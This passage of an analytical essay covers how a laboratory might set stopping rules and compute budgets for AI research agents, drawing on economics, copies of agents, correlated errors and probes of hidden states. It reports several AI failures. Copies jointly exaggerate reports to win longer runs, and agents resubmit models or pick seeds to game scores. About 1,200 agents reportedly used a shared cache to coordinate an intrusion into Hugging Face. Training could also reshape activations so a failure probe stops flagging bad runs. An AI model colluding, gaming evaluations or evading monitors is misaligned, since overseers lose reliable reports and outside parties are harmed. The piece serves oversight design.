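The advice depends on knowing the direction of the bias. He et al. assume throughout that the manager never wants to invest less than headquarters does. If the agent's ratio might be 1/3, planning for the largest bias is the wrong precaution, and the 24-day deadline earns the least of the five rules in that column.

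*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) allows the agent's bias to change sign. The agent might overreact, wanting more than the principal in good conditions and less in bad ones, or be too cautious in both. The principal can solve the problem separately on each side of the point where she and the agent agree, then join the solutions. With a cautious agent, she sometimes has to choose at random even at that point, because a guaranteed outcome there would attract agents that ought to act more boldly.

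McGovern and colleagues assume that the principal knows the agent's preferences in every circumstance, including where the agent's bias changes sign. A laboratory would need to know in advance, for example, that its agent gives up too early on ideas and too late on papers. Three of the paper's authors also co-wrote the later paper by He and colleagues, which incorporates this one.

Work by Alexander Frankel from 2014, which McGovern and colleagues discuss, comes closer to the laboratory's problem. In his model, the principal knows how often each circumstance occurs but is unsure of the agent's preferences. The rules that do best in the worst case link several decisions through rankings, budgets or quotas. For example, a laboratory with ten projects could give one agent 240 days to divide among them, all of which it must use. Because the total is fixed, an agent that prefers long or short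 runs could not lengthen or shorten all ten. It would have to show which projects it thinks deserve more time, which is the information the principal wants. This still requires an agent that can tell its better projects from its worse ones.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats the agent's values and accuracy as uncertain from the start, and analyzes whether to delegate at all, given the principal's beliefs about both. Trusting an agent with every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement on values, but the principal can delegate one kind of decision if the agent's better information outweighs the expected harm from its bias.

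In one of its examples, the sign of the agent's bias is unknown. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own, she would open it and gain 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but he values the contents either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she can't tell which. If he shared her values, delegating to him would raise her average gain to 2.33. With the unknown bias, delegating would give her an average of 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself.

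The framework covers single decisions and leaves sequences, such as deciding each day whether to continue a run, to future work. According to the framework, a principal who delegates often could learn from the results which agent to trust, but such trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

For stopping rules, a principal with many runs could learn the sign of the bias quickly. In the example, an agent with a ratio of 3 never quits before day 13, even if its prior is as low as 0.1. With a ratio of 1/3, about 44 percent of runs would end early by then, many of them on the first day. If ten runs all continued past day 13, she could almost rule out the lower ratio, because it would produce that result only about once in 300 times. She would have to let the agents stop freely during the test, and repeat it whenever the laboratory changed the model, its reasoning settings or the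 software.

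## What changes when the agent can be copied?

A laboratory that runs one AI research agent can start nine more copies of it. Guo's model has a single agent, so her deadline is measured in days. With several copies, the principal has to count agent-days instead, where an agent-day is one copy working for one day.

In the simplest case, copying only speeds up the work. Suppose ten copies work on the example's project, which has a prior of 0.5. They use computing ten times as fast as one agent and, if the project is good, reach a success ten times as fast. One more agent-day still costs 1 unit and brings an expected gain of 12p, so the principal's cutoff stays at 1/12. She reaches it after the same 24.0 agent-days of work, but in 2.4 calendar days. The bias also stays the same. The copies would like 35.0 agent-days, and Guo's deadline of 29.4 arrives just before the end of the third day. If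 the principal checked only once a week, she would find that the copies had used 70 agent-days.

In this example, the time saved raises the project's expected gain only from 35.8 units to 37.8, because the principal discounts the future by just 1 percent a day.

This calculation assumes that the copies report each success immediately. With ten copies, the principal then uses 16.5 agent-days on average, because many good projects succeed early. If the copies report only at the end, she always uses the full 24.

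It also assumes that no copy repeats another's work. If half the work is duplicated, an agent-day has an expected gain of only 6p, and the cutoff rises to 1/6. The principal should then stop after 32.2 agent-days, including 16.1 of new work. If she doesn't notice the duplication and stops after 24, the project still has a 23 percent chance of being good.

The last condition is that the laboratory cannot use a success on a larger scale than one agent could. Keller and colleagues study cooperating players who can all exploit a discovery once one of them has made it. With ten copies, a success would be worth 1,020 units instead of 120, and the cutoff would fall to 1/102. The copies should then work for a total of 46.2 agent-days, which takes 4.6 days. So the laboratory should search longer for a result that opens up work for all the copies than for one it needs only once.

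### Free-riding

Ten separate laboratories would not search for that long, because each would count only its own gain and leave the trials to the others. In the equilibria that Keller and colleagues describe, if the players switch roles only a finite number of times, one of them must be the last to experiment, and that player has no reason to go beyond the cutoff for a player working alone. The ten laboratories therefore stop after 24.0 agent-days in total instead of 46.2, and they miss about 9 percent of good projects instead of 1 percent. If they all behave alike, they also slow down as they approach the cutoff. Taking turns makes the search faster, but the total amount of experimentation stays the same.

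Copies of one agent need not free-ride on each other's experiments. If each copy values a success equally whichever copy achieves it, none gains by waiting for the others. But identical weights don't guarantee a common objective. A copy told to top a leaderboard, or to save its own budget, may prefer to let the others run the expensive experiments.

Watching each copy's effort more closely might make this worse. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Alessandro Bonatti and Hörner in which several partners work towards one shared success. When a partner can see that another has done little, the lack of success is less discouraging, so the first partner works harder later and makes up for the other's idleness. Partners who see only the successes put in more effort. But hiding the copies' activity from each other would lose the benefit of shared notes, so a laboratory should first give the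 copies a common objective.

### When copies fail together

Copying an agent weakens the assumption of independence more than any other. Ten copies of a model have the same training and tend to have the same gaps, so if one copy can't get a method to work, the other nine may fail too.

Suppose the project is good with probability 0.5 and, if it is good, this family of models can solve it with probability 0.5. The chance that the family can succeed is then 0.25, and the principal should stop it after 13.0 agent-days without success. By then, the chance that more work by these copies could succeed has fallen to 1/12. But the project is still good with probability 0.39, because the copies' failure may reflect only their own limits. The principal should therefore try a model from a different family rather than another copy. If the second family has its own 0.5 chance of being able to solve a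 good project, she should give it up to 9.8 agent-days.

She does even better by using both families from the start. After the first family has failed for one agent-day, the chance that it can succeed is 23.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the untried family. If switching is free, the best plan is to divide the work equally and stop after each family has worked for about 10.3 days.

Repeated attempts at coding tasks suggest that copies of an agent often fail at the same tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and software. The correlation between runs was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that every run on a task has the same outcome. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave each agent eight attempts at chains of 20 coding requests. Single attempts succeeded 39 to 67 percent of the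 time, so if the attempts had been independent, the agents would have completed at least 98 percent of the chains within eight attempts. They completed 60 to 84 percent.

The benefit of extra copies can also shrink quickly. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-related software tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt solved six more, and a third attempt solved one more.

Adding a different model can help more than adding another copy of the same one. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts on 68 repairs, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of those, close to the even chance in the example. Three leading models together solved 226 of the 250. But these are benchmark tasks, and a research project may have no solution for any model to find.

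Different models also share some weaknesses. When two models both failed a chain in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, they first failed at the same request in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 5.4 percent if the positions had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the second family in the example could solve only one in five of the good projects that the first could not, it should get 4.8 agent-days instead of 9.8.

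### Do copies pursue the same ideas?

Copies can also waste work by choosing the same methods. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports that when Chenglei Si and colleagues generated 4,000 research ideas with a language model in 2024, only about 5 percent were not duplicates.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the copies had closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23 percent. Copies with no assigned direction soon converged on a few approaches. When each copy started from its own loosely defined direction, the group kept trying different approaches,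 improved faster and finished with a better score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did not find the same benefit. Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of smaller models. The copies' proposals converged heavily. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. But teams with a wider range of ideas didn't score higher, and giving five copies five different human-written ideas didn't help.

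The kind of direction may explain part of the difference, since Wen and colleagues also got much worse results when they committed copies to specific ideas in advance. The quality of the obvious method may also matter, because if the method is good, having ten copies refine it is worthwhile.

Sharing results seems to help despite the risk of convergence. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where copies read each other's findings, the team of copies achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 percent. The comparison uses only one run with the forum and one without, so the difference could be luck.

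### The best of many runs

Copies give a useless method more chances to look good, just as repeated attempts by one agent do. In the earlier test, a useless method passes 5 percent of the time and a sound one 20 percent. Suppose each copy runs the test once, independently, and the principal learns only whether any copy passed.

| Copies | At least one pass, useless method | At least one pass, sound method | Factor by which a pass raises the odds |
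|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 1.5 |

If she knows how many copies passed, she can judge the method much better. A single pass in ten is slightly more likely with a useless method than with a sound one, so it should make her less confident. Two passes in ten raise the odds of a sound method about fourfold, as much as one pass in a single test. She needs the results of all ten runs, and chance has to affect each copy independently. If the copies share evaluation code with a bug, all ten may pass even with a useless method.

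The sliding deadline also needs adjusting. A milestone in the earlier example extends the deadline by 9.2 agent-days, which ten copies use up in less than a day. A bad project with ten copies reaches a milestone every two days by chance. If the principal still grants 9.2 calendar days for each milestone, the deadline moves 4.6 days later for every day that passes, even though every report is honest.

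Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of selection in their own results. Their best score for each behaviour was the highest of roughly 150, which biases it upwards. The winning methods still beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark for all ten behaviours, so luck can't account for the whole improvement. A monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 trajectories, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The agent copies in Wen and colleagues' study went further. They tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

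### Can copies check each other?

A principal with ten copies of an agent could ask some of them to check the others, and a well-known result in economics seems to support this. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a principal who can use payments can get honest reports from agents whose private information is correlated. One agent's information helps predict another's report, so the principal can offer each agent a bet on the other's report that pays off only if the agent is honest.

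Without payments, the result reverses. *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who must choose between two options, left and right. Each option has an agent who always wants it chosen. She might be dividing a budget between two departments, for instance. In one example, each agent privately sees a signal that is equally likely to be high or low. The left option is better if the signals match, and the right if they differ.

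If the signals are independent, both agents can report honestly. The chance of a match is one half whatever the left agent reports, so lying gains nothing. If the signals differ slightly more often than they match, a left agent with a high signal expects the other signal to be low, so it reports low to create a match. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that, in that case, only rules that ignore the agents' reports keep both agents honest. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) draws the same contrast between settings with and without payments.

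Copies on the same project don't compete in this way, but their common interest can lead them to mislead the principal together. Suppose two copies both know that the prior is 0.3. The principal promises to apply her preferred stopping time if their reports agree, and to stop at once if they don't. Neither copy gains by lying alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both exaggerate as a single agent would, they get the longer experiment they want. They can arrive at the same false number without communicating, because they are the same model and can do the same calculation.

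Agents may also find ways to communicate. Asaria and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security evaluations used a shared software cache as a message board and coordinated an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face. Instructing copies to work separately is therefore not enough, and the laboratory has to close the channels between them.

Even copies that report honestly add little as reviewers, because they make the same mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each accept one bad result in three. All ten will accept the same bad result about once in 59,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in three if they always agree. Real models are closer to always agreeing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to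 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models helps only partly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Discussion doesn't remove a shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked teams of small open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had not shared a bias, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74 percent. Three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged, so a principal would have been wrong to treat the new consensus as confirmation. These models were far weaker than current research agents, but Kim and colleagues' results give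 no reason to expect that stronger models will disagree more usefully.

The principal gains much more from variety among agents when she can recognise a correct result herself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In mathematics, a laboratory with a proof checker can identify most of the correct answers that any of its models produces. If it has to rely on the models' opinions instead, it may do only as well as a majority vote.

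*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies this concern to whole bodies of research. A hundred papers by copies of one model may each be sound within their stated uncertainty and still all rely on the same false assumption. Anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

### Restarting from a saved state

The principal can stop a struggling run and start a new copy instead of running copies side by side. In Guo's model, restarting would change nothing, because a good project has the same chance of success each day no matter who works on it. But a real agent accumulates files, notes and half-tested ideas, and restarting discards the useful ones along with the mistakes.

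Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to compare restarting with continuing under the same token limit. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 configurations. They also describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that passes the stopped run's code edits to its replacement. With one model, the system raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarting from scratch reached 66.8 percent.

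A saved state therefore seems worth keeping, though copies that start from it inherit its errors and are less independent than fresh ones. The deadline should stay the same whether the new copy starts from a saved state or fresh. After 24 days without success, the chance that the project is good has fallen from one in two to one in twelve, and starting a new copy doesn't raise it. If the principal gives every replacement another 24 days, the project can continue indefinitely without success.

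### Making agents compete for compute

Asaria and colleagues propose that agents compete for computing resources. In their system, called Research City, lead agents write proposals in response to a call with a fixed budget. Three automated judges score each proposal independently, and the best ones receive grants. A human writes the calls and sets the total budget but assigns no tasks. An agent can decline a call and explain why the work isn't worth doing, and skeptic agents can apply for grants to test other groups' results.

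Because the total is fixed, agents that exaggerate can take computing from a better project but can't extend the whole programme. They still have a reason to exaggerate. A single agent with ten projects would have reason to favour the best one, but when each project has its own agent, every agent has reason to call its own project the best. In the budget example of Kattwinkel and colleagues, consulting the departments helps the principal only if one department's information is also relevant to the other's returns. Agents are therefore more useful for reporting problems that affect rival projects, such as a flaw in a shared dataset, than for promoting their own.

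The early evidence is mixed. Research City has had about 10,000 agents, including the groups that carry out funded projects. They submitted around 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants, all with the broad aim of improving how language models learn from text. One group reported that growing a large model from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Other groups tested the underlying claim and did not all agree. Funding such tests at least makes the disagreement visible.

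Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with independent agents or a central planner using the same amount of computing, so the system's results don't show that competition caused the improvement. They cite a smaller 2025 test by Tennison Liu and colleagues, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

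Competition also caused problems. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, because writing one takes an agent almost no effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications or limiting how many each group may submit. In another case, an agent looked through the list of jobs on the shared computing system, mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

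## What can the principal learn by inspecting the agent's internal states?

Copies of an agent are poor checks on it because they share its errors, so the principal may learn more by inspecting the agent's internal states. A language model is a program, so whoever runs it can record the numbers its network computes at each step (called activations or hidden states). A probe is a small classifier trained on these recordings to estimate a property of the run, such as whether it will fail.

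### What a perfect reading would be worth

If the principal could read the agent's prior exactly, she could stop each project at her own cutoff of 1/12 instead of setting a common deadline. This would correct both errors of Guo's rule, which gives the least hopeful agents too much time and the most hopeful too little. She would not need to know the agent's bias, and she would not have to commit to anything in advance, because she would always stop when she wanted to.

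As the earlier comparison of rules showed, a perfect reading would raise the gain over the safe alternative only from 36.5 to 37.8 percent. The safe alternative is worth 100 units in total, so the reading is worth 1.3 units per project, or little more than a day of computing. If the agent's benefit-cost ratio were 10, the reading would be worth about 2.0 units.

Reading the agent's beliefs tells the principal a limited amount, partly because the agent doesn't know whether the project is good either. If the agent's prior is 0.5, a principal who reads it perfectly still faces even odds. A probe trained on the outcomes of earlier projects might be more informative, because it could pick up signs that the agent itself fails to use.

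### A flag shortens the deadline

Suppose a probe applied to the run at launch flags 60 percent of bad projects and 10 percent of good ones. A flag divides the odds that the project is good by six, and no flag multiplies them by 2.25. With a prior of 0.5, the principal should give a flagged project 6.1 days and an unflagged one 32.1, instead of 24.0 for both.

The principal need not stop a run as soon as it is flagged. She would earn 38.9 percent more than the safe alternative if she only shortened the deadline on flagged runs, compared with 38.2 percent more if she stopped every flagged run immediately. But if the flag comes after day 6.1, she should stop the run immediately.

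The principal earns more with this noisy probe than with a perfect reading of the prior, which is possible only if the probe measures something beyond the agent's own estimate. With priors spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, a probe that measured only the prior could flag at most 40 percent of bad projects while flagging 10 percent of good ones.

Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows the example with probes of different quality.

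| Share flagged | AUROC | Deadline if flagged (days) | Deadline if not flagged (days) | Average days spent on a bad project | Gain over the safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0.50 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 35.8% |
| 50% of bad, 40% of good | 0.55 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 35.8% |
| 60% of bad, 10% of good | 0.75 | 6.1 | 32.1 | 16.5 | 38.9% |
| 90% of bad, 10% of good | 0.90 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 6.4 | 43.0% |

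In every row, 91 percent of good projects succeed before their deadline, so a better probe here only reduces the time wasted on bad projects.

### Predicting failure from the first round

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a stopping rule from probes of this kind. They used three small language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent makes an item by following multi-step recipes, and in WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. They collected 800 runs for each model in each environment.

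After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to score the run's risk of eventual failure. If the score passed a threshold, the run was stopped. The thresholds were set jointly so that a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded survived all six checks.

In TextCraft, two of the models were already fairly predictable after one round, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. Prediction took longer in WebShop, where one model's AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, and another's was close to chance until after the second. When the rule had to keep 90 percent of successes, it saved 25 to 60 percent of the tokens, depending on the pairing. When it had to keep 95 percent, it saved 14 to 45 percent.

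Visible behaviour gave a weaker signal than internal states. Ruan and colleagues replaced the probe with a model that used features such as error messages, the length of the agent's output and the probabilities of its words. In the most extreme case, with 95 percent of successes kept, the savings fell from 41.6 to 9.9 percent. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it. However, they chose features that took little compute, and a more elaborate monitor of behaviour might do better.

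A laboratory would also want assurance that the rule keeps the intended share of successful runs. Ruan and colleagues test the finished rule on fresh runs. Even if the rule stops none of the successful ones, showing with 95 percent confidence that it keeps at least 95 percent of successes requires at least 59 successful runs, and showing that it keeps at least 99 percent requires 299. These minimums don't depend on the quality of the probe.

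Collecting enough labelled runs takes far more computing for research than for a shopping game. In the example, about 45 percent of runs succeed by day 24, so 59 successes take about 130 runs and 2,100 days of computing. If the laboratory made those runs only for the test, on projects whose answers it already had, it would need about 700 later projects to recoup that computing at 3.1 units each. Ruan and colleagues also warn that changing the tasks or the agent means collecting new labelled runs and refitting everything.

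The stopping rule is conservative when successes are scarce. In a third environment, ALFWorld, the weakest model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, and the rule saved 2 to 4 percent of the tokens because it rarely stopped a run.

### A hard task or a failing run?

TextCraft runs last at most twenty rounds and WebShop runs at most ten. A research agent works for days, so it would help to know what the probes detect before extending the result to such agents.

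Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that failure predictors often score highly by recognising hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across all twenty attempts, but it can't tell success from failure within either task.

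They therefore compared successes and failures on the same task by the same model. For the hidden-state test, they used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Laguna-XS.2, with ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Probes that read at most the first ten turns scored 0.51 on average for both models. The Laguna sample was large enough to rule out a score above about 0.55, but not to rule out a weak signal. Ruan and colleagues' probes may therefore owe much of their early success to differences in difficulty between tasks.

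This would make a monitor unreliable for catching a single run going wrong, but a principal deciding how long to fund a project wants to know about the project as a whole, so the difficulty of the task is useful information. In a replay of the Qwen model's recorded runs with a limit of two million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 tasks by favouring those that looked likely to succeed with few tokens, compared with 53 by taking the tasks in turn. The first figure is a little inflated because the method relied on each task's average token use, which a laboratory would not know in advance.

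The principal may not need to inspect the agent's internal states to predict failure. Across different tasks, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far predicted failure better than the best Laguna probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports that two kinds of probe did worse than a simple length rule at finding the step where a model's reasoning failed.

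A project can also be good even if the present model family can't solve it. Suppose, as in the earlier example with two model families, that the project is good with probability 0.5 and the present family can solve half of the good ones. A probe flags 60 percent of the runs that can't succeed and 10 percent of those that can. After a flag, the chance that this family can succeed is 5 percent, below the principal's cutoff, so she should stop the run at once. But the project is still good with probability 0.37, and if a second family has its own even chance of solving a good project, she should run it for up to 9.1 days before abandoning the project.

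### Longer runs and stronger models

Signals specific to one run get stronger as the work goes on. In a collection of runs by older Llama models, the score of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' predictor, which used only behaviour, rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. A late reading can still be useful in a long project. If the example's probe were read on day 10 instead of at launch, the principal would earn 38.7 percent more than from the safe alternative. If it were read on day 20, the principal would still earn 37.2 percent more.

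*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) tested how far ahead probes can predict whether an agent's code will pass its tests. The study collected the runs from which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took their hidden-state data, along with thousands more on a second benchmark. Half of all the runs lasted at least 52 steps. The probes estimated whether the current code would pass with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They could also predict, to some extent, whether the code would pass after edits the agent had not yet made. For Laguna, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. These figures compare runs across tasks, so they too may partly reflect task difficulty. Twenty-five steps is also a small part of a project that runs hundreds of experiments.

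Among 17 models on another benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were harder to predict from behaviour. Predictions within a task scored 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, no better than guessing. This is discouraging because a laboratory would presumably use a strong model for its research.

They also found that, with Laguna, a monitor needs a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 before ending runs early solves more tasks on a fixed budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. The comparison is demanding because the tokens were already going to the most promising tasks, and the monitor could only end a run, not shorten its deadline. But using such a monitor to shorten deadlines would probably help little. In the second row of the table, where the AUROC is 0.55, even a principal who sets both deadlines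 perfectly gains less than a tenth of a unit.

### One probe for every price

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov et al., 2026) uses probes to decide when a model has reasoned long enough about a question. Its system, BELT, separates prediction from decision. As the model works, the probe estimates whether the model's current answer is right, whether its answer would be right if it reasoned to its natural end, whether a right answer will be available at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A very simple rule then uses these estimates and the price of a token to decide whether to stop.

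Guo's theory also separates the principal's estimate of the project from her cutoff. When the price of computing halved in the earlier example, her cutoff fell but her estimate did not change. With BELT, she would keep the probe and refit only the simple rule. Handling five token prices this way took about 1/55 of the processor time that a rival method needed to train a separate controller for each price.

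BELT saved an average of 41 percent of the tokens with one small model and 51 percent with another across five mathematics benchmarks, without loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues trained the probes only on mathematics, but the probes also worked on programming problems and in two text games played by an agent. This is better evidence of transfer than Ruan and colleagues have, because they recalibrated their rule for each environment.

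Much of the saving comes from models that go on reasoning after they have found the answer. A research agent with a failing project has the opposite problem, because it keeps working without having found one. BELT's third prediction is the most relevant here, since it indicates whether an unsure model is making progress or stuck.

### What the written reasoning reveals

A principal without access to activations can still read what the agent writes as it works. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated forecasts tend to be too optimistic, but the written reasoning might contain doubts that are missing from the forecast.

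*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations so far, and asked another language model to predict it from the written reasoning. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, while the models kept writing as if they had not settled on one. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its text and its activations at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS still showed a gap, about half as large as on the easy questions.

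Research tasks are more like the hard questions than the easy ones, which is a reason to take an agent's written doubts seriously. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's estimate also shifted a lot. An agent that writes that it may have been wrong is therefore probably not just imitating careful thought. Written confidence is weaker evidence of the agent's internal state, since an agent can write several pages of confident planning while its activations indicate a different conclusion.

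An agent's stated reasons for continuing a project deserve particular caution. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the choice flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. Calling a tool is a much smaller decision than continuing a project, but an agent's plan for another week's work might also be a justification for a choice it has already made.

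### Who can look, and what training does to the reading

All of these probes need access to the model's internals. A customer who rents a closed model through an online service normally gets only its text. She could ask the developer to run the probe for her, but a developer that charges by the token earns more from a longer run, so it would be a biased source, like the agent. A laboratory that runs an open model can run the probes itself. Open-source software can already export hidden states during a run, although Ruan and colleagues did not measure the time or money this takes.

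A laboratory that owns the weights can also make the probe unreliable by training the agent to avoid its flags. If training rewards runs that the probe doesn't flag, the agent can earn the reward by choosing better projects, or its activations can change so that the probe no longer recognises a bad one. The reward doesn't favour the first outcome over the second. Lovén and colleagues' result about stated confidence follows the same logic. Ruan and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both worked with models whose weights stayed fixed, so their results don't show how a probe would perform under this kind of training. The safest course is to keep the probe out of training and to check it regularly against runs that the laboratory lets continue despite a flag.

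### When to pay for a look

The models so far assume that inspection is free. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) considers a principal who can pay to verify what an agent knows, when the agent always wants a higher action than she does. If the cost is low enough, her best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely below the threshold and can go higher only by asking for verification, after which she grants the action that is best given the verified information.

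In the example, the threshold would be the deadline, day 29.4. An agent that reaches it without success could ask the principal to read its prior, and she would then apply her own preferred stopping time. If the prior is 0.9, she grants 16.6 more days, and reading the prior is worth 16.7 units to her. If it is 0.7, she grants 3.1 more days, and the reading is worth half a unit. She refuses an extension if the prior is below 0.632.

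Unfortunately, an agent loses nothing if she refuses its request, so every agent that reaches the deadline without success would ask for more time. In the earlier count of a thousand projects, 269 agents would ask, but only 92 deserve more time. A look is worth about 1 unit on average across all 269, so she should offer the escape clause if a look costs less than a day of computing. Using an existing probe probably costs less than that, but a week of an expert's time probably costs more.

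The principal could instead deter false claims by checking some claims at launch. Suppose agents report their priors, she grants her preferred time for each report, and she stops a run immediately if a check exposes a lie. An agent with a prior of 0.3 gets 15.5 days if it reports truthfully and would get 26.5 if it told its preferred lie undetected. Checking one such claim in thirteen is enough to deter it. An agent with a prior of 0.1 gets only 2.0 days if it reports truthfully, so it has little to lose by lying, and she would have to check about two claims in three.

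The results in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) also depend on what the agent stands to lose. The agent finds one project after another and wants the principal to accept any of them, while the principal wants a good one. She can pay to check a claim of quality, and if she catches a lie she accepts nothing afterwards. When checks are cheap and there is plenty of time, she checks less and less often as a final date approaches. On that date she will accept whatever the agent has, so the agent has more to lose from being caught in a lie as the date gets closer. If time is short and a bad project is worse for her than none, she may have to check more often towards the end.

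An agent that wants to keep working has the most to lose from being stopped at launch, when all its computing time lies ahead, and little to lose near the deadline. Random checks therefore work best early, when the evidence for probes is also weakest. The principal must also commit in advance to stopping the project if a check indicates a lie. A project with a prior of 0.3 is still worth running for 15.5 days after its agent has lied about it, so she hurts herself by stopping it. With a noisy probe, she would also sometimes stop a project whose agent had told the truth.

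## How large a compute budget matches the optimal cutoff?

To apply a stopping rule, a laboratory must convert the cutoff into a compute budget, which is the most money, tokens, processor hours or clock time a run may use. The conversion is simplest for a project that aims at a single discovery and ends once the agent makes it. Let V be the value of the discovery to the principal and c the cost of a day's work. Discounting makes little difference over a few weeks, so the calculation omits it.

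If the project is good with probability p, the next day of work brings the discovery with a probability of about λp. The day is therefore worth λpV on average and costs c. The principal should continue as long as the first amount is larger, so her cutoff is

p* = c/(λV).

Guo's principal continues partly because a success would tell her to carry on with the project. Here a success ends the project, so that extra reason disappears and only the day's own return counts. Converting this cutoff into a date as before gives

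T = (1/λ) ln[ p₀/(1−p₀) × (λV−c)/c ],

and the budget is c times T.

In the running example, a success was worth 120 units to the principal and 340 to the agent, and a day of work cost 1 unit. If a unit is $1,000, then V is $120,000, c is $1,000, and the deadlines are the same as before. The cutoff is again 1/12, and a project with a prior of 0.5 gets 24.0 days, or $24,000. The agent acts as if V were $340,000 and would like to spend $35,000. If priors are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the best common cap is $29,400. The principal's gain is still linear in the prior, so the condition that set the 29.4-day deadline doesn't change.

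This money version is a new derivation for one-off discoveries, not a result from Guo's paper. It gives the best single deadline but doesn't prove that a deadline beats every other possible rule. Guo showed that for the discounted model.

The budget is a maximum, so average spending is lower. At a prior of 0.5, the average run costs $16,500 and earns $38,000 after costs. A laboratory with a hundred such projects should therefore expect to spend about $1.65 million, although the caps add up to $2.4 million. A cap set in money also applies unchanged to several copies of an agent, and a milestone that would postpone the deadline by 9.2 days instead adds $9,200 to the budget.

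### When successes are rarer

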